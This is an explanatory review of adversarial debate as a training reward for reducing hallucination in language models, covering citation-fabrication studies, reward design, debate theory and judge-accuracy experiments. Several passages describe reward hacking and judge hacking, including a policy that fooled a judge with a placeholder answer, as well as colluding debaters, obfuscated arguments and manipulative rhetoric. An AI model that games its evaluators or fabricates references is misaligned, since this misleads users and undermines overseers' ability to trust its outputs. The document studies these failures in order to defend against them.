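# Using structured debate as a reinforcement learning signal to reduce hallucination in language models

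## Background on hallucination, debate and reinforcement learning

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece according to probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. These models answer questions fluently, but some of what they state as fact is false or unsupported by the sources they were given. Researchers call this hallucination. One proposed remedy is to train a model through debate. A second model argues against its answer, a judge decides whether the answer stands, and the verdict is used as the first model's training signal.

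*Artificial Hallucinations in ChatGPT* (Alkaissi and McFarlane, 2023) reports a medical case of hallucination from early 2023. The researchers asked ChatGPT how the amino acid homocysteine causes osteoporosis, and it gave three mechanisms. Two agreed with the literature. The third linked homocysteine to a vitamin K-dependent step in making the bone protein osteocalcin. Vitamin K deficiency does act through that step, but homocysteine does not. When asked for references, ChatGPT supplied five, each with an identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical papers, but none of the titles existed. One was a supposed 2002 article on homocysteine and bone metabolism, whose identifier belongs to a paper about titanium staples in urological surgery. When the researchers asked for more recent sources, ChatGPT returned the same list with new years.

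The most obvious citation error is citing a source that does not exist. A model can also invent a quotation from a real paper, or cite a real paper for a claim it does not support. If ChatGPT had cited a real article on vitamin K and osteocalcin for its claim about homocysteine, every bibliographic detail would have been correct, but the claim would still have been false. Some of these errors are easier for an opponent to prove than others. An opponent can search a catalogue to show that a paper does not exist and use a program to check a text for a quotation, but deciding whether a paper supports a claim takes a reader who understands both.

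Hallucinations also differ in what they contradict. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. If the prompt includes a record listing a dose of 5 milligrams and the model's summary gives 50, the error is intrinsic. The invented article on homocysteine is extrinsic. Someone checking the answer already has the evidence needed to catch an intrinsic hallucination, but has to find it for an extrinsic one.

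Newer models still make these errors, at rates that vary widely by model and test. In February and March 2026, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, asked ChatGPT-5 70 orthopaedic questions five times each, with web search available. They classed 7.13% of the 2,736 references as fabricated, but this included papers missing from PubMed, some of which may be real. Only 49.34% were correct in all seven bibliographic details, and the share that were reliable could be lower, because nobody checked whether the papers supported the advice. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, turned retrieval off and had three models cite from memory on topics in neurocritical care. Although they instructed the models not to fabricate, 28.3% of the 300 references did not exist, with rates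 of 8% for DeepSeek-V3, 27% for GPT-5.3 and 50% for Grok-4. The two studies used different models and questions, so comparing their results does not isolate the effect of web search. Some models do much better. In *Trust, truth and transparency*, a study of AI-generated surgical information, five of nine models gave no hallucinated references, while Grok 3 had a rate of 34%.

### Why ordinary training can encourage guessing

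Developers train a language model in two stages. Pretraining fits it to a large body of text, and post-training adjusts it to give useful answers. Kalai and colleagues offer a separate explanation of hallucination for each stage.

Their account of pretraining starts from facts that follow no pattern. Spelling has regularities that a model can learn; a stranger's birthday has none. They compare the task of generating statements with a simpler yes-or-no task, in which a classifier receives a mixture of valid statements and random errors, half of each, and has to tell them apart. Any language model can serve as that classifier if one labels as valid every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. They then prove that, approximately,

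generative error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate on the yes-or-no task.

The exact version of the bound subtracts two correction terms, which are small when false statements far outnumber valid ones (a birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones) and when the model's probabilities are well calibrated. So a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will also produce false ones, even if its training text contained no errors. In one special case, the bound implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

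A model could still avoid the falsehood by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training often fails to teach this because of how most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, are scored. A correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both earn zero. If a guess has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p*, and the expected score of abstaining is 0, so guessing scores better on average however small *p* is. In their example, a model that always signals its uncertainty and never hallucinates ranks below an otherwise similar model that guesses whenever it is unsure. If a wrong answer lost one point instead, the expected score of a guess would be *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, and guessing would beat abstaining only when the guess was more likely right than wrong.

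An IBM news article on the research describes a comparison that fits the argument. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini looked more accurate than a small GPT-5 model, but it guessed far more often instead of abstaining and made more mistakes, with wrong answers 75% of the time.

This establishes an incentive, but not how much of any particular model's hallucination comes from it, and there are other possible causes. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) discusses the argument alongside a mathematical result by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input. If they are right, training can reduce hallucination but cannot eliminate it. The same paper also cites the finding that human raters prefer responses that agree with them, so training on their preferences can reward agreement over truth. It also cites evidence that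 larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and can evaluate their own answers. This is encouraging for reward-based remedies, because if a model's internal signals already separate firm knowledge from guesswork, training may mainly have to reward the model for acting on them.

### Reinforcement learning and the source of the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own answers, whereas in supervised training it learns to copy example answers. The model being trained is called the policy. It produces several answers to each question, which differ because generating them involves random choices. A person, a program or another model then gives each answer a numerical score, called the reward. The training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely,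 and the process repeats with new questions.

Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, give the core of one common form of this update as

(R(y, x) − b) ∇ log π(y | x).

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to question x, and the term with ∇ is the change in the weights that raises this probability fastest. R is the reward, and b is a baseline such as the average reward. Training makes answers that score above the baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely.

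This formula uses only the number, not the reasons behind it. Suppose the policy produces two answers to the homocysteine question, identical except that one includes an invented reference. If the scorer favors answers with references and never checks them, the answer with the invented reference gets the higher reward, and training makes invention more frequent. If the scorer checks the reference and marks the answer down, training makes invention less frequent. Whether reinforcement learning reduces or increases hallucination therefore depends largely on where the reward comes from.

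In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the result, such as by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution or by running code against tests. The reward is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. This reward is hard to exploit when the check is complete, but Srivastava and Aggarwal point out that a policy can exploit gaps in a set of software tests. RLVR also uses the exam-style scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise, since "I don't know" earns the same zero as a wrong answer. Checking only the final answer also leaves the statements before it unchecked. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports that models trained with outcome-only reinforcement learning tended to produce more false or fabricated statements in their reasoning.

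Many tasks have no answer key, and no simple program can decide whether a literature review is sound or whether a paper supports the sentence that cites it. For these tasks, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a second language model to read the answer and assign the reward. This extends training to almost any kind of writing, but the second model's mistakes also affect the reward.

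A policy that trains for long enough against a fallible judge tends to find the judge's mistakes. Raising the reward without doing the task better is called reward hacking or, more narrowly, judge hacking when the reward is a judge's verdict. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) demonstrated the problem in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using mathematics questions whose answers they knew but withheld from training. When a single model trained against a weaker judge, its reward kept rising while its accuracy rose briefly and then fell. Their experiment did not measure hallucination, but the same danger applies, because a judge that treats a complete-looking reference as a mark of quality will reward fabricated ones.

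### Two meanings of debate

Debate training is meant to help the judge by giving the model an opponent. However, the literature on hallucination uses "debate" for two procedures with different incentives.

In deliberative debate, several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own, with no reward for winning. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) used copies of a model in this way and asked them to reach a consensus. When a model is unsure of a fact, its copies tend to give different versions of it, which they then correct or leave out of the final answer. Because the gain comes from comparing independent attempts, the method does little against an error that every copy shares.

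In adversarial debate, a proposer model gives an answer, a critic model argues against it, and a judge decides between them. The debate is zero-sum, so the critic gains by exposing errors that the proposer would otherwise keep repeating.

Debate can also take place when a user asks a question or during training. The 2023 work uses the first approach, which leaves the models' weights unchanged and requires running several models for every answer. In the second, developers use the results of debates to change the weights. Training can use either deliberative or adversarial debate. For example, *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains a single model to revise its reasoning when it meets other opinions, which prepares it for deliberative debate and involves no adversary.

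*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced adversarial debate to the field as a training method. Two agents would learn by self-play, in which a model improves by competing against copies of itself, as Go programs had done. A human would judge which agent had given the most true and useful information. After training, the agent could state its answer without a debate. The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues stated that only experiment can settle whether this holds in a given setting.

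Kenton and colleagues kept this design with a language model as the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they keep only the proposer's first answer for deployment and discard everything after it. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the merits of the case, and they accept that it may lie as long as the proposer's answers are correct. This could complicate efforts to reduce hallucination because the same weights usually play both roles, so a model that learns to cite carefully as proposer may also be learning to make false accusations as critic.

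### The claim that debate training reduces hallucination

Debate could train a model to check its citations. If a proposer answers the homocysteine question by citing the invented 2002 article, the critic can look up the identifier, find that it belongs to the paper on titanium staples, and report this. The judge then rules against the proposer, and the update makes that kind of answer less likely. If the source is genuine and relevant, the critic has nothing to report and the proposer keeps its reward. Over many rounds, a policy that can search for a source before citing it, or can detect that its memory is doubtful, should learn to check first because doing so earns more reward.

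Each step can fail. The critic needs access to the source, and the judge must accept true accusations and reject false ones. If the judge favors whichever model sounds more certain, the proposer has little reason to check its sources. The proposer can also avoid criticism more easily by citing nothing or by making claims too vague to refute, so a measured fall in fabricated references might reflect either tactic. A proposer that checks its sources during a debate may or may not do so when a user asks an ordinary question.

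Few experiments test whether training language models through adversarial debate reduces hallucination. Most experiments with this kind of training measure something else, such as the accuracy of the judge or of answers to mathematics problems, and most experiments that train models to hallucinate less don't include an opponent. Some of the literature nevertheless treats the benefit as settled. Srivastava and Aggarwal say that debate and self-play training exposes hidden errors, which reduces hallucination and makes answers more accurate without large collections of human labels. They cite no source for this claim, and a few lines later they warn that debaters may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of seeking the truth.

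## How a debate becomes a reward, and when that reward favours checking

Reinforcement learning requires a numerical reward, so the text of a debate has to be converted into a number. The conversion rules determine what the policy learns, and a small change to them can make avoiding citations earn more reward than checking them. Kenton and colleagues describe their procedure in enough detail to follow a training step from start to finish. Their debates were about mathematics, not citations, so the example below applies their rules to the homocysteine question.

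### One training step

The policy first acts as proposer. It receives the question, reasons in a hidden section, then writes a visible answer. Suppose the answer claims that homocysteine interferes with a vitamin K-dependent step and cites the invented 2002 article.

The same model then acts as critic, with a different prompt. It sees the question and the visible answer and writes an attack, for example that the article's identifier belongs to a paper on titanium staples. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and penalised any excess in proportion to its length. In some runs the proposer also wrote a rebuttal, which earned the same reward as its first answer.

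A separate judge model, whose weights stay fixed throughout training, reads the exchange and votes for or against the proposer. Its vote can change from one run to the next, so the researchers ran the judge eight times on each debate. If *r* is the share of votes for the proposer, the proposer's reward is *r* and the critic's is 1 − *r*. For example, if six of the eight votes favour the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25.

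The algorithm then needs a baseline for this question to compare the 0.75 against. Kenton and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm and do not state how it sets its baseline. A common public method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. Suppose four answers score 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. The mean is 0.5, so their advantages (their differences from the mean) are +0.25, 0, 0 and −0.25. If the proposer looked up its reference in the first answer and invented one in the last, this step reinforces looking references up and discourages inventing them.

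Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which turns ±0.25 into about ±1.41. If the four answers had won five, four, four and three votes instead of six, four, four and two, the result would still be about ±1.41. A one-vote gap would change the weights as much as a two-vote gap, even though it is more likely to be noise.

These comparisons only make sense within one role. A critic facing a sound answer will usually receive a lower reward than a critic facing a bad one, however well it argues, so its critique should be compared only with other critiques of the same answer. To do this, Kenton and colleagues pick one turn at random for each question, generate everything before it once, and then sample several versions of that turn. They continue the debate from each version to a verdict, but update the model only on the text of the chosen turn. When a debate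 consists of an answer and a critique, about half of each batch trains each role.

Each answer is scored relative to the others in its group, so if all four cite the invented article and lose equally badly, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing about checking. It has to check at least occasionally, by chance or because the prompt asks it to, before the reward can reinforce the habit. The critic's responses are also compared with each other, which can favour false accusations. When a citation is genuine, a response that admits this may win no votes, while one that makes a false accusation and persuades two of the eight judge samples earns 0.25.

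Kenton and colleagues observe in their blog post that the critic has an advantage because it reads the proposer's answer before choosing where to attack. The proposer cannot wait to see which reference the critic will challenge, so it has to check its references before writing its first answer, the only part of the debate that developers keep for deployment.

One of the rules would have to change for citation training. In the mathematics experiments, the judge ruled only on whether the final answer was correct. Under that rule, a critic that exposed a false reference beneath a correct answer should still lose. A judge of citations would need to rule on the citations themselves, which could be easier. Kenton and colleagues point out that in mathematics, a judge that finds a flawed step may still have to solve the problem to know whether the final answer is wrong. A nonexistent reference is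 itself a fault, so the judge has nothing more to work out.

### Other ways to build the reward

Some researchers assign each debater a side. In the earlier experiments that Kenton and colleagues contrast with their own, debaters argued over reading questions with two possible answers, and each had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong one. A debater assigned the wrong answer cannot raise its reward by switching to the right one. It may still learn to quote accurately if the judge penalises false quotations, but it also practises defending false conclusions. This design is better suited to testing whether debate helps the judge than to training a model to answer truthfully.

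Other methods use the majority answer among several agents as the label and reward answers that match it. If most of the agents make the same error in a reference, these methods reward the incorrect reference.

A debate can also take place entirely inside the judge. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to propose research ideas. For each question they took a published paper, hid its solution from the policy, and asked three copies of a larger model whether the policy's idea matched the paper's abstract. Two copies, the Analysts, broke both ideas into their methods and argued about whether they matched. The third, the Evaluator, read their exchange and gave a reward of 1 or 0. Neither Analyst is rewarded for winning and the policy never takes part, so the exchange is closer to deliberative debate, although the researchers call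 it adversarial. The reward also depends on a reference answer, which most citation tasks would lack.

Salimi and colleagues built the panel because their policy kept exploiting simpler judges. In one case, the policy wrote a placeholder, "... the answer part ...", where the idea should have been. The judge, which could see the real abstract, filled in the missing idea while reasoning, found that it matched the abstract, and awarded a 1.

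The researchers compared judges on 177 cases that seven experts had labelled by majority vote. A single judge had a precision of 0.85, meaning that 85% of the ideas it accepted were real matches. One Analyst with an Evaluator reached 0.906, and the final panel reached 1.00. However, the panel's recall was only 0.300, so it rejected 70% of the ideas that the experts considered matches. Its precision may also be lower in training. The researchers chose among many prompts and panel designs using the same 177 cases, and a policy in training can exploit judging errors that a fixed set does not reveal.

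On 30 open research questions, experts rated the trained model's ideas above the original model's for novelty (3.43 against 2.83 out of 5) and effectiveness (3.38 against 2.93), but slightly lower for feasibility (3.13 against 3.29). The trained model chose the best of ten attempts. Because the experts did not rate a model trained with a single judge, these scores do not show how much of the gain came from the panel. The study also did not measure hallucination.

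### When checking pays

All of these designs produce a reward, but whether that reward favours checking depends on a few quantities. A simple model can show how they relate. The model is this reference's own illustration, not a published result.

A proposer gives an answer with one citation. If the proposer does not check it, the citation is false with probability *q*. Checking always replaces a false citation with a true one. The critic's attack succeeds with probability *d* against a false citation and with probability *f* against a true one. The proposer's reward is 1 if the attack fails and 0 if it succeeds, minus *c* if the proposer checked the citation.

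Without checking, the expected reward is

*q*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*).

With checking, the citation is always true, so the expected reward is

1 − *f* − *c*.

Subtracting the first expression from the second gives *q*(*d* − *f*) − *c*. Checking therefore pays when

*q*(*d* − *f*) > *c*.

Suppose that 30% of unchecked citations are false, that attacks succeed against 80% of false citations and 10% of true ones, and that checking a citation subtracts 0.05 from the reward. The average reward is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.69 for an unchecked citation and 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 for a checked one, so checking raises it by 0.16. The same condition holds if the reward is a share of votes, with *d* and *f* as the average shares that the critic wins.

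If *d* equals *f*, the left side of the condition is zero, so the reward never favours checking if checking takes any effort. This is true however often the critic wins. For example, if a critic defeats 80% of false citations and 80% of true ones, the proposer's expected reward is the same whichever kind it cites.

For the same reason, a strict judge can provide a weak incentive. If Salimi and colleagues' panel judged citations as it judged ideas, its perfect precision would correspond to *d* = 1 and its recall of 0.300 to *f* = 0.7. Most good work would fail along with the bad, so the difference would be only 0.3, less than half the 0.7 in the example above.

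The incentive to check also shrinks as the model improves. With the other numbers unchanged, the reward stops favouring checking once *q* falls below 0.05/0.7, or about 7%. DeepSeek-V3, with the 8% rate that Seifi and Seyfi measured, would be just above this threshold. A model that can tell which of its memories are doubtful does better by applying the condition to each citation separately. It can look up a reference it half remembers and skip one it knows well, so training may lead it to check selectively.

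The same arithmetic shows when a proposer gains by citing nothing. Let *s* be the probability that the judge accepts an answer without a citation. In the example a checked citation earns 0.85, so if *s* is 0.9, the proposer earns most by leaving the citation out. If *s* is 0.75, a proposer with a search tool will check, because a checked citation earns more. A proposer without a search tool will drop the citation, because citing unchecked earns 0.69 and not citing earns 0.75.

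The reward needs a separate rule for answers that admit ignorance. In the mathematics experiments, the proposer's prompt stated that every question was solvable, and an answer without a final result in the required format received a negative reward. That is reasonable for competition problems, but on factual questions the same rule would score "I don't know" below a wild guess. It would therefore encourage guessing even more strongly than the exam-style scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

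Checking also requires something to check against. Kenton and colleagues told the critic in its prompts that it had no search tool or calculator. Without search, a proposer can only consult its own memory again. If doing so corrects a fraction *h* of the false citations, the condition becomes *hq*(*d* − *f*) > *c*. With *h* = 0.2 and the other numbers as before, the left side is 0.042, which is less than *c*, so the reward no longer favours checking. A critic without search also catches fewer false citations, which lowers *d*.

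### Why honesty should win under optimal play

The condition takes *d* and *f* as given. The formal theory of debate addresses why a false claim should lose more often than a true one when the judge knows less than the debaters.

Irving and colleagues analysed debate using computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They replaced the human judge with a program *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. They gave the debaters unlimited computing power and considered which questions *H* could settle by judging the debate.

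Without help, *H* can settle only the questions that it can solve itself, a class known as P. If one model supplies a solution *x* and *H* merely checks it, the class grows to NP, the questions whose solutions are easy to verify once someone has found them. If a critic can reply with *y*, the proposer has a winning strategy when

there is an *x* such that for every *y*, *H*(question, *x*, *y*) = 1.

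The proposer needs an answer that no reply can defeat. Each further turn adds another quantifier, either "there is" or "for every". When the number of turns can grow polynomially, optimal play lets *H* answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

In their example, the proposer states how many prime numbers lie below a million and how many of those lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the critic points to that half. The proposer then splits the disputed half in the same way. After about 20 rounds the dispute concerns a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has done only addition, subtraction and one primality test, but a proposer that lied about the total loses to a critic that can find the error,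 so the proposer's best strategy is to give the correct total at the start.

A debate over a literature review could work the same way. The review may contain a hundred references, but the critic picks one and the judge checks only that one. The others still matter because the critic could have picked any of them.

This works only if the judge can trust what it finally examines. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin toss, which two agents cannot usefully debate if nobody reveals the coin. In their experiment with images of handwritten digits, two agents revealed pixels to a classifier that could see only those pixels, and each agent tried to make the classifier choose its answer. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. An agent could reveal an unrepresentative pixel but not a false one. A quotation that a program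 has matched against its source gives the judge similar protection, because a debater can choose it misleadingly but cannot make it up.

The PSPACE result assumes that both sides play optimally and that the judge applies its rules without error. Irving and colleagues describe it as an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They hoped that self-play would lead to an equilibrium, where neither agent can gain by changing its strategy alone, and that both agents would be truthful there. Kenton and colleagues also note that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try as hard as they can to win, and that two models that colluded could fool the judge.

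### Arguments too long to check

The original argument makes the large assumption that computing power is unlimited. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, pointed out that it could require the honest side to simulate an exponential number of steps. They designed protocols in which an honest debater needs only polynomially many steps, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially many. However, the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that a human can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this written argument can be too long to produce even when the model's own reasoning is short.

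Breaking a claim into parts and following only one of them keeps the debate short, but it lets a dishonest proposer hide an error among the parts. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and they had no solution to this problem of obfuscated arguments.

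*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates obfuscation with a number that is the product of two large primes. A dishonest proposer claims that the number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into intervals, and says that none of the intervals contains a factor. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the number is not prime, so both know that one of these statements is false. But finding the false one means factoring the number, which no known method can do efficiently. The critic has to pick a statement to challenge almost at random and will usually pick a true one, so the dishonest proposer usually wins.

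Their protocol replaces the critic with an estimator, which does not have to find the error. The proposer, which they call the prover, answers the question and breaks its answer into subclaims. The estimator assigns each subclaim a probability of being true. The proposer then picks a subclaim and states whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. In the next round, the proposer breaks that subclaim down further, and the estimator's new probabilities are used to test the old one. In the final round, the judge's verdict is used instead. The proposer gains in proportion to the estimator's error if it named the right direction and loses in proportion to that error if it named the wrong one. The estimator receives the opposite amount.

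Suppose the final round is about the subclaim that a certain trial supports a drug, and the estimator gives this a probability of 0.9. A proposer that says "too low" gains 0.1 if the judge finds that the trial does support the drug, and loses 0.9 if it does not. If 0.9 is an accurate estimate, bluffing gains 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0 on average. A proposer that has read the trial can name the right direction every time, gaining 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and 0.9 in the tenth. Its average reward in this round is therefore 0.18, which it earns by knowing something the estimator doesn't.

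The same rule weakens obfuscation, because the estimator can express reasonable doubt without having to find the flaw. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 0.1 probability of being false. The proposer probably picks a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1, and so earns little reward.

This also puts honest proposers at a disadvantage, because an estimator can cast small doubts on every part of a sound argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be *ρ*-stable, meaning that if each subclaim has a probability of at most *ε* of changing from its true value, the conclusion has a probability of at most *ρε* of changing. In their example, two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so *ρ* = 4. An argument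 that fails if any one of 20 subclaims is false has *ρ* = 20. A review that rests on many independent studies suits the protocol better than a chain of reasoning in which every citation is essential.

The main theorem has two parts. If an honest proposer can answer every subclaim and the argument is *ρ*-stable, its expected reward over *n* levels of breakdown is at least 1/*ρ*ⁿ⁺¹, whatever the estimator does. And for every strategy of the proposer there is an estimator, needing only moderately more computation, that holds the proposer's average reward to at most

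(probability that its answer is correct)/*ρ*ⁿ⁺¹ + *η*,

where *η* is an error that extra computation can shrink. The second part holds even for unstable arguments, so when the protocol fails, it fails by rejecting sound answers. It follows that if the proposer commits to a strategy and the estimator responds as well as it can, then under these assumptions the proposer's best strategy is to answer almost all questions correctly.

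The guarantees can be weak in practice. With *ρ* = 4 and two levels, the honest proposer's guaranteed reward is only 1/64, and training would have to detect differences of that size despite the noise of a real judge. The proven bound on the estimator's computation also contains a factor of 2³ᵐ for *m* subclaims per level. This is about a billion for ten subclaims, so the result is useful only when the proposer splits each claim into a few parts. A revision dated July 2026 corrected the paper's definition of stability and an error in its main theorem.

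### Training small models on the protocol

The theorem shows that a good strategy exists, but not that gradient updates will find it. Guan and Hou (2026) report the first attempt to train language models on prover-estimator debate in *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The proposer and estimator started as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model and were then trained separately. Two larger commercial models judged the final subclaims by majority vote over repeated checks.

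The researchers updated the estimator every iteration, penalising the squared difference between its probability and the judge's verdict. They updated the proposer with GRPO every fifth iteration, and added a penalty for drifting from the original model. Training ran for up to 100 iterations.

Neither model clearly learned its role. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 with no upward trend, and its squared error fluctuated widely. The proposer's average reward was mostly negative, and its outputs stayed close to the original model's. Runs with three-billion and eight-billion-parameter models gave similar results, with the proposer's reward close to zero. In a transcript from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims were mostly unrelated to the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 even though it had access to the passage.

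Guan and Hou compare these results with the theory's assumptions, which are a well-calibrated estimator, stable breakdowns of each claim, players that respond to each other's strategies, and a reliable judge. In their runs, the estimates did not improve consistently, the subclaims drifted off topic, the proposer hardly adapted, and the judge's verdicts gave noisy rewards that tracked correctness only weakly. These failures also made each other worse, since an incoherent subclaim is hard to judge and a noisy verdict gives the estimator little to learn from.

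They conclude that the mismatch between the theory's incentives and gradient training is structural and not a matter of scale, but their experiment is too small to establish that. They updated the proposer once every five iterations, or at most 20 times in 100 iterations, so it is not surprising that it barely changed. They list small models, shallow debates and limited computing power among the likely causes, and they did not test obfuscated arguments, the problem that the protocol was designed to solve. They also measured calibration and reward, not hallucination. The study does show that the incentive had no visible effect on models that could not yet break down a claim or estimate whether a part of it was true.

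Guan and Hou's first proposed repair is to make the final verdict more reliable by ending debates on claims that a program can verify, such as whether a passage contains the quoted evidence.

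## Tests of whether debate helps a judge recognise false claims

How much a judge's verdict needs correcting depends on how often judges get debates right. Several research groups have measured this without training any debaters. They have existing models debate questions with known answers, then count how often the judge picks the correct answer.

The results matter for training because the verdict becomes the reward. In the citation example above, checking pays when *q*(*d* − *f*) > *c*. Suppose researchers measure a judge's accuracy, *a*, on an even mix of true and false citations. Then *a* is the average of *d*, the share of false citations that lose, and 1 − *f*, the share of true ones that survive. It follows that *d* − *f* = 2*a* − 1, so checking pays when

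*a* > ½(1 + *c*/*q*).

With the earlier values of *q* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.05, the judge has to be right more than 58.3% of the time. If only 8% of unchecked citations are false, it has to be right more than 81% of the time.

These tests cannot show how debaters behave after training against the judge. Training could lower the judge's accuracy if debaters learn which false arguments it accepts, or raise it if critics learn to find errors faster. None of the studies below measured hallucination in a trained policy.

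The best-known early results come from reading comprehension. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) both used QuALITY, the set of questions about long passages that Guan and Hou later used to train their models. The debaters, who were people in the first study and language models in the second, could read the passage, but the judge could not. In both studies, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single debater argues unopposed.

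A judge that cannot see the passage starts near chance, so any relevant quotation helps. Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the passage. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) take this as a sign that some of the early gains came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking. Kenton and colleagues (2024) likewise found that debate had little benefit over asking the judge directly when the debaters had no extra information.

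### Human judges

People who judge factual claims often already have an opinion about them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (NeurIPS 2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. In the debate condition, two copies of GPT-4o, supplied with references, argued over three rounds, one that the claim was true and the other that it was false, and the judge could question them. In the consultancy condition, a single copy argued for a randomly assigned side.

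Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies, in which a consultant argued one side without an opponent. Consultancy was most harmful when the consultant argued for the false side to judges who had started out right, only 49.3% of whom kept the correct answer. Among people with mainstream views, correct judges switched to the wrong answer less often when there was an opponent, in 8.6% of debates compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

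The ten-point gap between debate and consultancy probably overstates the benefit of debate, because the consultant had to defend a false answer half the time, while a real proposer would usually defend an answer it rates as likely to be true. The 6.9-point rise over the judges' first answers doesn't depend on the comparison with consultancy. At 70.1% accuracy, *d* − *f* is about 0.40, so in the example, checking a citation would raise the proposer's average reward by 0.3 × 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.07.

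*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on topics that few people know well. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments. For each pair, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for one statement each in three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

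Debate raised these judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The gain from debate is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is not clearly better than guessing, since the percentages are consistent with 38 of 92 people answering correctly before the debate and 53 after. Because the group started below 50%, a debate that only made people doubt their first answer would also have raised their score. In the citation example, 57.6% is just below the 58.3% accuracy at which checking becomes worthwhile.

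Carro and colleagues also asked a separate group about a related statement after the debate, to see whether a corrected belief carried over. Accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% before the debate. They took this as a sign that the benefit extends to related questions, although the result did not differ significantly from chance. Combining several people's verdicts worked better. When the researchers weighted each vote by the voter's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other first did not improve accuracy further.

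In both studies the debaters tried to persuade the judge, but they had no instructions to exploit known weaknesses in human judgement. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested debates that did exploit them in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They took four detective stories with known culprits and had one model accuse the culprit while another accused an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches to manipulate the judge, by making them longer, filling them with jargon, adding logical fallacies, or anchoring the judge on information presented early. Neither side was allowed to invent facts.

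Each of 369 participants read one debate. Rewriting one side's arguments in a manipulative style moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers rewrote the true and false sides equally often, so the shift did not arise because the rewritten side was right more often. The study was too small to establish an effect for any single style. It may also overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because the researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges towards the rewritten side and none away from it.

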